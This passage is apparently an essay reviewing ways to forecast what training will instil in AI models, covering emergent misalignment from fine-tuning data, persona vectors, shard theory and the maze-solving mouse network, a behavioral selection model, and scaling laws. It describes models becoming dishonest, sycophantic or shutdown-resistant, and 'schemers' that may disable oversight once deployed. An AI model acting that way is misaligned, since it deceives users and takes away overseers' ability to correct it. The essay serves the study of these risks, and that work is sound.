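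A control experiment suggests that the security holes alone did not cause this. In the control, as the forum post *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment* recounts, users explicitly asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the broad misalignment disappeared. A forecaster who had simply counted the security holes would have made the same prediction for both datasets and been wrong about one of them. (Developers can exploit the same effect by adding training instructions that limit unwanted generalisation.)

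Researchers usually measure the effect by asking open-ended questions and having another language model grade the answers. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, describes a typical procedure. The fine-tuned model answers each of eight questions 150 times. The grader scores every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

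The rates vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice, across 168 questions outside those subjects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the rate in Llama 3.3 70B from 0.0% to 40.7%. The dataset doesn't have to contain anything harmful. *Position* reports rates of 5.88% and 4.52% among coherent answers after training on aesthetic and scatological preferences, slightly above the 4.01% that earlier researchers found with insecure code. These studies used different models and questions, so the differences between their rates can't all be due to the data.

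### Whether experts see it coming

Developers need forecasts of such effects most when the data look harmless. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case at Anthropic in which a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The effect was discovered only after the model's release.

Only dozens of such cases were known, so Ye and colleagues automated the search for more. Their system generated datasets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tuned a small model on each and measured eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. It favoured datasets that increased one of these behaviours, read like ordinary training data and gave language-model judges little clue to their effect. The search produced 6,575 datasets. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet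 a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

The researchers then showed 64 of the datasets to people who work in machine learning and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions, and 63% were right. Guessing at random would have given 50%, because many of the datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, was right 86% of the time.

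Both scores look weaker when compared with a forecaster who always answers that the small model will become more likely to resist shutdown. That answer was right for about 67% of the datasets, slightly better than the human experts did. GPT-5.6 Sol also usually gave that answer when it missed the behaviour a dataset was built to cause. If only the intended behaviour counts, the experts scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, with chance at 12.5%. But the search favoured surprising datasets, so these scores probably underestimate how well either would do on ordinary ones.

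In the same study, 72% of the datasets had their effect on all five of the other models that Ye and colleagues tried, including one eight times as large as the original model. The effects therefore depend largely on the data, which is somewhat encouraging because a forecaster can read the data before training. But among the datasets that all the automated judges had got wrong, only 53% had their effect on every model, and some effects did not recur when the researchers repeated the training.

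### Measuring the data before training

Instead of reading a dataset and guessing, a forecaster can measure how the existing model responds to it. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced one way to do this in 2025, called persona vectors. To find the direction for a trait such as sycophancy, they have the model answer the same questions in a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic manner, average its activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains how to screen data with the result. For each training example, the forecaster compares the activations for the answer in the dataset with those for the model's usual answer and measures the difference along the trait's direction v:

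projection difference = (activations for training answer − activations for usual answer) · v / ‖v‖

If the average is well above zero, training on the dataset will probably make the model more sycophantic. The company could apply this method to answers that got a thumbs up. The method uses internal activations, but only those of the model the company already has. It doesn't predict the circuits that training will build.

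Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested persona vectors and several rival methods. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, and trained copies of four language models on one value at a time. Then they measured how each copy's adherence to the other values had changed. The forecasts used only the similarity between the directions for two values. The best of the methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured changes. Comparing written descriptions of the values reached 0.05, so the descriptions barely helped to predict how training on one value would affect another. Even the best result was well below the highest possible score, which was about 0.89. A perfect score was impossible because the similarity between two values is a single number,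 while training on the first can affect the second differently from the reverse.

Another approach is to imitate the effect of training on the model's activations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's activations over a dataset, added a multiple of that average while the model answered test questions, and recorded how its answers changed. They tried this on datasets that seem unrelated to a particular animal, place or politician but are designed to make a model favour it. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers that named the favourite were:

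| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts are good. The third gets the direction right but fails to predict a near-total takeover, and the last is entirely wrong. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, but a real forecaster would have to choose the strength without knowing the outcome. The forecasts took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning.

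Chen and colleagues' forecaster, which scored 0.80 at ranking possible failures, doesn't look inside the model. An AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes towards each failure. The highest rating serves as a measure of how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines the ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model chose bad answers beforehand. The forecast depends mostly on the measure of breadth. Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on datasets it hadn't seen and on five models more capable than those used to fit it. About 22% of the possible failures in the test occurred, so always predicting 22% would have given an average squared error of about 0.172. The forecaster's error was 0.134, a real but modest improvement.

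### Carrying a rate from one subject to another

A forecaster may also want to know how far a behaviour will spread beyond the subject of the training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. The rates on two subjects followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on training subject)

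The function Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on the new subject 31% of the time. If its rate on medicine were 84%, its rate on the new subject would be 54%.

For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models, whatever the learning rate or length of training. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophantic ones. For sycophancy, the line was close to one that predicts the same rate in both subjects. If that held for the assistant, a forecast of 15% for the subjects in its training data would also apply to the rest.

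Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rate on the training subject in the trained model, so someone using these lines before training has to estimate that rate another way. The lines can also shift. When the researchers trained only the last three layers of a network, a given rate of unsafe advice on the training subject came with less spread, provided the model had learned the behaviour well, but sycophancy spread as before.

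Other studies suggest that how far a behaviour spreads depends partly on how similar the new situation is to the training data. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that behaviours spread less when the training context was further from the model's default persona. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that activations from before fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards. Li and colleagues' correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour fits this pattern, but they calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result. It is therefore better evidence of a general trend than that distance can predict the answer to a single prompt.

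### Situations that nobody listed

The main objection to predicting dispositions is that they hold only over a stated range of situations. Brown and Young could test every pair of their 24 objects, but nobody can list every conversation an assistant will have. A forecast may be right about every listed situation and still miss a serious failure in another. A network may even have two goals that its tests don't distinguish, like the one in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) that heads for cheese in some mazes and for the cheese's old location in others.

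Research on emergent misalignment shows how much the choice of dispositions matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates could differ markedly in which behaviours had changed. Even a model with a low overall rate could have changed a lot in one behaviour. When Chen and colleagues removed the training examples that their forecaster had flagged, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions but showed little sign of improvement in open-ended conversations. So the forecaster helped improve a disposition that the researchers could easily measure, but perhaps not the one that users would encounter.

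Small changes to the data can matter as much as the choice of questions. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

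Tests can also miss rare behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tested each model with 1,344 answers. A model that gave no bad answers in a test of that size could still have a true rate as high as about 0.2%, or some 2,000 bad answers in a million, assuming the answers were independent.

Defenders of predicting dispositions can reply that a network's internals matter only through their effect on behaviour. If a circuit never changes what the assistant does in any situation it will meet, the company has no reason to worry about it. On this view, if the list of situations is too short, the company should add to it or find a rule for extending the results to other situations. Mukherjee and colleagues' lines and the link between distance and misbehaviour are both such rules.

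The reply is right about what ultimately matters to the company, but a forecaster still has to think about internals. A rule for unlisted situations needs some measure of which situations are alike, and the network may not group them as a person would. Brown and Young had to assume that their agents respond to colour and shape. Li and colleagues measured distance in the original model's activations, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that the spread of unsafe advice depended on which layers they trained. A forecaster can leave the future network's circuits unspecified, as all of these researchers did, and judge the forecast entirely by behaviour. But to predict whether an assistant that flatters users about their essays will also flatter them about their symptoms, the forecaster needs some idea of what the two situations have in common for the model.

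## The case for predicting influences on decisions

The main reason to predict influences on decisions is to forecast behaviour in conversations that nobody has listed. For example, an assistant might flatter users about both their essays and their symptoms because the same internal computation becomes active in both conversations and pushes the answer towards approval. Someone who could predict that computation and what activates it could forecast the assistant's behaviour in other conversations, without having to work out how the network implements the computation.

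Like circuits, influences on decisions matter most when two networks behave alike in training for different reasons. *From personas to intentions* argues that samples of ordinary behaviour can't distinguish such motives, and that researchers also need to examine the networks' internals and to intervene. Shard theory is an attempt to predict which influences a network will learn.

### How reinforcement forms a shard

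Pope and Turner began with people, and *Shard Theory* retells their example of a baby who enjoys juice. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the computations that led to it, such as grabbing the pouch, moving around to look for it and working out where it might be. These computations later become active in similar situations and push the baby towards juice, so together they form a juice shard. Reinforcement can strengthen thoughts as well as movements. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, and so contributes to a friendship shard.

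In a network, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning changes the weights after each action by

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log p(action | situation)

Here θ is the weights, η is the step size and R is the reward. The last factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and the reward sets how far the weights move in that direction. Computations that helped produce a well-rewarded action therefore tend to gain influence. The reward is a number in the training procedure, and the formula doesn't require the network to represent or pursue it. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* makes the same point by noting that if R were always zero, the weights would stop changing and the agent would keep behaving as before.

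An agent could still learn to pursue reward, for instance if thoughts about reward often came before well-rewarded actions. According to shard theory, we just shouldn't assume that it will. Most shards are expected to concern things in the agent's model of the world, like juice. Active shards are said to "bid" for plans, but this is a metaphor, and the theory doesn't specify how the bids combine.

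Replying to readers of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Turner wrote that, according to the theory, trained agents will have several goals that become active in different contexts. The theory also claims that we can predict which goal becomes active from how closely a situation resembles past reinforcement, and which goals form from the training schedule. A bolder version claims that developers could start with the values they want and work backwards to a training schedule that produces them.

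### Putting a number on an influence

No agreed procedure picks out the shards in a network, so a forecaster needs something simpler to measure. One workable choice is the change in the log-odds of an action when a researcher alters an internal variable in a stated context:

influence = ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of the action before the alteration and p′ the probability after it. Suppose strengthening the assistant's displeasure signal raises the assistant's chance of agreeing with a false claim from 30% to 55% when the facts are uncertain, but only from 10% to 11% when they are settled. The influence is 1.05 in the first context and 0.11 in the second. Before training, the forecaster could have predicted an influence above 0.5 when the facts are uncertain and below 0.2 when they are settled.

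Log-odds are more useful here than percentage points because they measure how large a push the network received. Going from 1% to 11% is a change of 2.50 in log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% is a change of only 0.41. In a choice between two actions, if several influences each add to an action's score, their effects on the log-odds also add up.

The forecaster also has to specify how the researcher will find and alter the variable. Nobody can know beforehand which direction in activation space will encode displeasure, but the forecaster can specify a procedure, such as fitting a probe to labelled conversations and shifting the activations a set distance along the probe's direction.

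### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

The best-known test of shard theory used a network that another group had already trained. The network has about 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. It takes a picture of a maze and chooses moves for a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner. During training, the network was rewarded when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 region. Training continued until the mouse reached the cheese nearly every time. For the test, the researchers put the cheese anywhere in the maze.

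Before releasing their results, Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer published a questionnaire describing the network and its training. They asked readers to post probabilities and promised to publish the findings however they turned out. Some questions were about behaviour, such as which distances in the maze would affect whether the mouse took the cheese. Others were about probes, about redirecting the mouse by editing activations, and about whether the network had one objective, several contextually activated goals or "something else weirder".

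Three respondents gave these probabilities, in per cent:

| Proposition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe halfway through the network locates the cheese with over 70% accuracy | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Editing at most 0.1% of activations can send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes | 20 | 60 | – |
| The network has a single objective that it plans towards | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| It has several contextually activated goals | 40 | – | 20 |
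| It has something weirder | 50 | 99 | 70 |

The respondents made these predictions after the network had been trained, and respondent A had talked to the team about its results. But they still had to reason from a training set-up to goals, which, according to shard theory, we should learn to do. The last three rows are the exercise's weak point. All three respondents favoured "something weirder", and B wrote that the answer about several goals depended on the definition. No scoring rule could settle that question, because nobody had said what would count as each answer.

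The behavioural questions were easier to check. Respondent A expected the mouse to head for the top right unless it came within about five squares of the cheese, and thought straight-line distance would matter rather than path length. Another respondent expected it to go directly to the cheese in small mazes, but to the top-right region first in large ones.

The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner instead. The researchers concentrated on mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of these. A statistical model using four distances predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3% of mazes that weren't used to fit it. The researchers then analyzed 5,239 mazes with a decision square more carefully and kept three of the distances. These gave an accuracy of 82.4%, compared with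 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

The mouse was more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was close to the top-right corner and few steps from the decision square. Shard theory would lead us to expect the first effect, because cheese near the corner resembles the cheese that earned rewards in training. A simple agent that gives the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounts delay would choose based only on the number of steps to each.

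The third distance was the straight line from the decision square to the cheese. Turner had proposed testing its influence before the project began, based on shard theory, and this influence was the team's most distinctive behavioural prediction. The first analysis supported the prediction, but straight-line distance and number of steps were highly correlated (0.886), and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. The researchers came to regard the evidence for the effect as weak.

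Another prediction failed. The researchers had expected the mouse to be more drawn to the cheese when the decision square was near the training region, again because such situations resembled rewarded ones. Their first model showed the opposite effect, but the later analysis treated this as a statistical artefact, so the data showed neither the predicted effect nor a reliable reversal. Respondent C had given the prediction only a 40% chance of being right.

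The team had also expected two main goals, cheese and corner. In some mazes the mouse settled well below the corner region, and the researchers at first dismissed these cases as exceptions. Later they concluded that the network had more than two shards. That may be true, but if a theory lets researchers add a shard for each surprise, they need to state beforehand which results it could not explain.

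### Steering the mouse

The evidence from inside the network is stronger. A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the picture of the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* identifies eleven channels that track the location of the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive where the cheese is and mostly negative elsewhere. Setting a single activation in that channel to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze.

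The researchers could also make the mouse ignore the cheese. They recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in the same maze, then subtracted the difference at every step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. For a maze that went from one median to the other, that is a very large change of −4.9 in log-odds.

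Subtracting the difference seems to have kept the rest of the network from detecting the cheese, instead of making cheese less attractive. The researchers first thought they had found a general motivation to seek cheese. Adding the difference should then have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it had almost no effect. A difference taken from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was in about the same place.

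In the discussion of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, one reader therefore asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Grietzer replied that different channels seem to start computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Turner added that any motivation must ultimately consist of parts that aren't motivations. Turner is surely right, but the log-odds measure counts both beliefs and motives, so a forecaster can't use it alone to tell them apart. If altering the displeasure signal changes the assistant's answer, the signal might be part of an urge to placate people, or it might inform some other goal, such as getting a thumbs up.

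The steering also works only to a limited extent. The researchers replaced the eleven cheese channels' activations with those from other mazes. On average, the probabilities of the mouse's actions changed by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes and by 1.26% when it was not. For eleven other channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The pattern was as expected, but Turner thought it was a bit weaker than it should have been.

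Turner also estimated informally that altering about eleven activations, or 0.03% of those in the layer, would redirect the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. If so, respondent A's doubts about steering to a wide range of places were reasonable. In *Paper*, a summary of their formal write-up, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) report that redirection worked less well in larger mazes, and that altering all the cheese channels worked better than altering channel 55 alone. They also show that the mouse was harder to send to places far from its usual route to the top right, so the corner apparently still attracts it when the researchers alter the activations.

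*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* later located some of that pull in the last convolutional layer, where many channels effectively mean "go up", "go right" and so on. When the cheese was outside the training region, these channels often indicated the way to the top right instead of to the cheese. But influences need not have their own parts of a network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found that an agent trained with several targets selected among them mainly through regions of strongly negative activation, without developing specialised channels. A forecast of one channel per target would have been wrong, even if a forecast of what the agent pursued in each context had been right.

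### Which influences training selects

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) gives a more explicit method for predicting the influences that a training set-up produces. It calls any computation that affects an AI's actions a cognitive pattern, which is close to what Pope and Turner mean by a shard. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. The forecaster therefore asks, for each candidate motivation, how much acting on it would increase that motivation's later influence.

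In this model, a pattern's influence is the difference between the AI's action probabilities with and without the pattern, measured, for example, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the mouse whose probability went from 0.81 to 0.03, the divergence is about 1.48 if the choice is treated as "cheese or not". Unlike a change in log-odds, the divergence is never negative, so it gives the size of an effect but not its direction.

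Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. An agent that wants only to pass correct tests will lose reward whenever a test is wrong. An agent that wants a high reward recorded in its log files will do well if it raises that number by passing tests, but it gains nothing in training by editing the log. To work this out, the forecaster draws a causal diagram from the agent's actions, through their consequences, to the pattern's influence once the system is in use.

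In a simplified version of this diagram, three kinds of motivation can do equally well:

- A fitness-seeker pursues reward, or its own influence, for its own sake.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, and seeks influence as a means to it.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motivations that together produce the best-rewarded behaviour.

All three may behave identically in training, but the difference matters once they are deployed. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) explains that a schemer may then try to disable oversight, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently.

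Since selection can't separate them, the forecaster also needs to know how likely each was to begin with. That depends on what the model learned from imitating text, which motivations are simple for a network to represent, and how much reasoning they require. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* loosely compares this to Bayesian updating. Suppose a forecaster gives the assistant a 70% chance of having a bundle of habits, 20% of the intended honesty and 10% of approval-seeking, and selection multiplies these by 3, 1 and 4. After rescaling, the chances are 78%, 7% and 15%. Selection favours approval-seeking most, but it remains unlikely because it started at only 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the starting chances or the multipliers for a real system, so the selection model is better for organising an argument than for producing a forecast.

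The model suggests some coarse predictions. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a separate motivation for each may be enough. If they train on many kinds of task, general motivations such as reward-seeking should gain influence, because they apply where the agent has no existing habit. *Physics of RL* (2026), a toy mathematical version of the model, adds that some motivations may become dominant because they improve faster during training.

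The model also suggests ways to separate motives that look alike. In one, called an honest test, developers credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an AI that mainly wants to preserve its influence should refuse. Developers could adapt this test to the assistant by convincing it that correcting a displeased user in the current conversation will earn a thumbs up. An approval-seeking assistant should then correct the user, but one with a habit of yielding to displeasure should still yield.

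The model has some acknowledged gaps. If an agent is penalized for an early attempt at some trick, it may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded, and its eventual motivations will depend on a long chain of such accidents. The model provides little information about these cases. According to shard theory, they should be common, so the two approaches partly disagree about how much the details of a training run matter. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that an AI's own reflection, which the model omits, might be the main cause of its motivations.

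### Does shard theory forbid anything?

Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, asked whether advanced AI would look like a coherent optimiser of utility or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". These descriptions can overlap, because a utility function gives each outcome a number, and those numbers can depend on context. The maze researchers suggested a utility function that might fit the mouse. It gives value at every step for being near the top-right corner, adds a fixed bonus for cheese, discounts the future and treats the game as continuing after the mouse reaches the cheese. They doubted that it would survive detailed testing, but they hadn't ruled it out.

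The vocabulary of shards is just as flexible. Redwood Research acknowledges in a footnote to its model that we can describe any behaviour as a collection of context-dependent motivations, each aimed at whatever the AI does in that context. Redwood sees this as an advantage because the same framework then covers both goals and habits, but a description that fits every possible outcome can't predict which one will occur. Latent policy gradients avoid this problem because the rule that turns a training history into values is fixed before anyone looks at the agent's choices. Shard theory has no comparably precise rule.

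Only its claims about training can therefore rule anything out. Some of its proponents hold that an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences but relatively little on its architecture, and that developers can still shape those values reliably. In networks trained on modular addition, however, the frequencies learned depended on the architecture and also on the seed, which no reward schedule would control. This is some evidence against that combination of views, but it doesn't refute them, because frequencies aren't values.

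A more important disagreement is about whether agents maximise reward. When training covers only one kind of maze, "go to the top right" is a good substitute for "get the cheese". As training covers more kinds of task, fewer substitutes will match the reward everywhere, and training will tend to weaken agents that pursue the imperfect ones. On this view, "the agent maximises reward" is, like Newtonian mechanics, not strictly true but a good first approximation in most situations.

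A defender of shard theory answered with the story of a gunsmith who knows natural selection but little biology. The gunsmith reasons that wolves will evolve rifles, because wolves with rifles would have a great advantage over other wolves. The advantage is real, but no series of mutations would produce a rifle. Similarly, training can reinforce only what an agent tries. If a game had a glitch worth a million points that required 300 exact moves, an agent would probably never discover it.

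The reply shows that knowing the reward function isn't enough, but it also applies to shard theory, which would need those same details of exploration and learning to predict which shards will form. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* accepts the definition of a shard but reports difficulty deriving non-obvious, falsifiable predictions from it for simple reinforcement learning. It also reports Turner's own view that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake.

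Turner nevertheless thinks the maze result counts against extreme confidence that training selects for reward-maximising goals. The network learned to favour the top-right region, although going there didn't by itself maximise reward, since the mouse still had to find the cheese among the region's squares. A sceptical reader doubted that anyone held the extreme view, because it would imply that networks simply memorise their training data. The influences on the network's decisions also worked well together in training, where the mouse nearly always got the cheese. The result therefore shows that an agent with a mixture of goals can get reward, but not that a more capable agent trained more broadly would keep the mixture.

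### The bets

One critic argued that the mouse's network was too weak for us to learn much from it, and that better-trained agents would look more like pure cheese-finders. The critic proposed training DreamerV3, a general learning system that builds a model of its environment, on the same mazes. The critic would have bet at even odds that it would find the cheese in more than 90% of the test mazes, and gave about a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. One of the maze researchers would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. That researcher offered to bet that shards describe even GPT-4 better than the pursuit of a single objective does.

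The critic also predicted that an agent trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region would find the cheese more than 95% of the time, and the earlier experiments apparently confirmed this. The researcher agreed that this was a good prediction, but had seen videos in which even that agent missed the cheese, and thought it sometimes still headed for the top right.

The critic then asked what shard theory predicted for a new case, in which the cheese appeared in either the top-right or the bottom-right corner during training. The researcher expected that a mouse that failed to find the cheese would end up far to the right, either high or low, but wasn't sure whether the network would learn a general tendency to go right, a separate shard for each corner or something else. This was a usable coarse prediction about behaviour, but shard theory gave no definite prediction of which influences would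 form, even in a small network with a completely known training history.

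## The case for predicting only aggregate statistics

One response to such difficulties is to predict only aggregate statistics, rather than particular influences, circuits or features. Nobody can follow every molecule in a bottle of air, but the pressure obeys a simple law because it averages over an enormous number of them. A theory of training might predict averages over many weights or examples, such as the loss on new text, and leave specific concepts to be identified by people who examine the trained network.

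Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors set out such a programme in April 2026 and called it learning mechanics. The name compares training to physical mechanics. The slope of the loss moves a network's weights through the space of possible weights, much as a force moves an object through physical space. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to deal mainly with coarse statistics because these have followed the simplest laws so far. Many details of a training run may also not matter to an average. For example, networks trained on addition modulo 113 used different frequencies from seed to seed, but predicting only the loss may not require knowing which ones.

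They want the theory to start from the description of a training run and eventually derive any assumptions it makes along the way. It should make quantitative claims that simple experiments can refute. It should cover the course of training, the internal representations and the final weights together, but leave out most of the detail, since a theory that kept all of it would be useless. They also want it to be intuitive, to help with practical work such as designing datasets, and to include an explicit account of where it fails.

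### Two coarse predictions

One existing law meets several of these requirements. In typical networks that train on all their data at every step, the sharpest curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stays near it. If the step size is 0.01, a forecaster can predict a curvature of about 200 before the run without looking at the data. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley in the loss with curvature s, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weights' distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, so the steps overshoot further and further if s is above 2/η. Theorists can largely explain why the curvature stops there, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

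Unlike this number, another coarse prediction does give information about concepts. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. The multiplier therefore helps predict whether a network will learn new features, much as the Reynolds number indicates whether a flow will be turbulent, but it doesn't predict which features the network will learn.

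A related analysis shows how to adjust the learning rate as a network gets wider so that it keeps learning features. Developers can then tune the learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a large one. This method, maximal update parameterization, is the best-known practical success of the theory.

### Loss curves and their exponents

The most widely used aggregate laws are neural scaling laws. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power law in the amount of data, the size of the network and the computing power. For data, the law is

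L = E + A/D^α

Here D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and A sets the size of the reducible part. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) cites two estimates of α for the Chinchilla language models, 0.28 from the original researchers and 0.37 from a later fit. With ten times as much data, the reducible loss would fall to 52% of its former value under the first estimate and 43% under the second.

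Developers measure these exponents in small runs and extrapolate to large ones. This does predict something about the large run, but it depends on earlier training runs. Simon and colleagues regard calculating the exponents from the data and the architecture as a decisive test of any explanation of scaling laws, but no theory can yet do this reliably across realistic settings.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have made the most progress on the exponent for data. A model can use a word to predict another word n places later only if it has enough data to detect the correlation between them. These correlations weaken roughly as n^(−β), while the random error in measuring them from P tokens shrinks as 1/√P. Setting the two equal gives the longest context that the model can use:

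n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

With more context, the next token becomes less uncertain, and the uncertainty above its minimum falls as n^(−γ). Substituting n* for n gives

reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

In a collection of short stories, γ is about 0.325. If β were 1 (an invented value), a model trained on a hundred times as much data could use ten times as much context, and its reducible loss would fall to 47% of its original value. The formula closely matched the measured exponents for two styles of language model, trained on the stories and on Wikipedia articles.

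This forecast still uses trained models as well as the text. Long contexts are too numerous to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the models' losses. They also assumed that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

Liu and Gore argue that the exponents barely depend on the data at all. Their formula is

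L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time adjusted for the learning rate, m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers and L₀ is the irreducible loss. They trace the exponent 1/3 to softmax, the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The width term comes from interference between features, because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and the depth term comes from layers averaging out one another's errors. The data and the details of the architecture change only the coefficients.

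The formula fits several published families of models, although Liu and Gore acknowledge that their hypothesis needs more testing. If they are right, we can learn almost nothing from a scaling exponent about which features a model will learn from a dataset. The two theories may partly describe different situations, since Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited by their data, while Liu and Gore mostly consider models that keep receiving new text.

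### From a smooth curve to separate skills

Eric Michaud, who co-wrote the learning mechanics paper, had earlier proposed a way to connect loss curves to something more like concepts. In the quanta model (Michaud et al., 2023), a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta. The network has either learned a given skill or not, and it learns the most useful ones first.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains how this can produce a scaling law. Rank the skills by how often a model needs them, and suppose that the frequency of skill k is proportional to k^(−a), with a above 1. A model that has learned the first n skills loses accuracy only on the rest, so

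reducible loss ∝ Σ_{k>n} k^(−a) ≈ n^(−(a−1)) / (a−1)

With a = 1.5, learning 100 times as many skills cuts the reducible loss to a tenth. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, this requires a network 100 times as large, which gives an exponent of 0.5 for size. The rarest skill the network learns is 1,000 times as rare as before, so training requires 1,000 times as much data to include enough examples of it, which gives an exponent of 1/3 for data. Each skill may appear suddenly, but the loss curve looks smooth because it is the sum of many small drops.

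*Position*, a 2025 paper on layerwise linear models, recounts how Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. A two-layer network trained on these puzzles showed the expected scaling. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the same exponent for data, (a − 1)/a, and compares it with experiments at five values of a. At a = 1.5, the predicted exponent was 0.333 and the measured exponent was 0.340. The average error across the five values was about 0.015.

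For language models the evidence is weaker. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts the exponent for network size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. If a is exactly 1, the model implies that larger networks perform no better than smaller ones, which is false. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments on random walks in which the loss followed a power law although the data contained no explicit one. A power law in the loss is therefore poor evidence that skills follow a power law.

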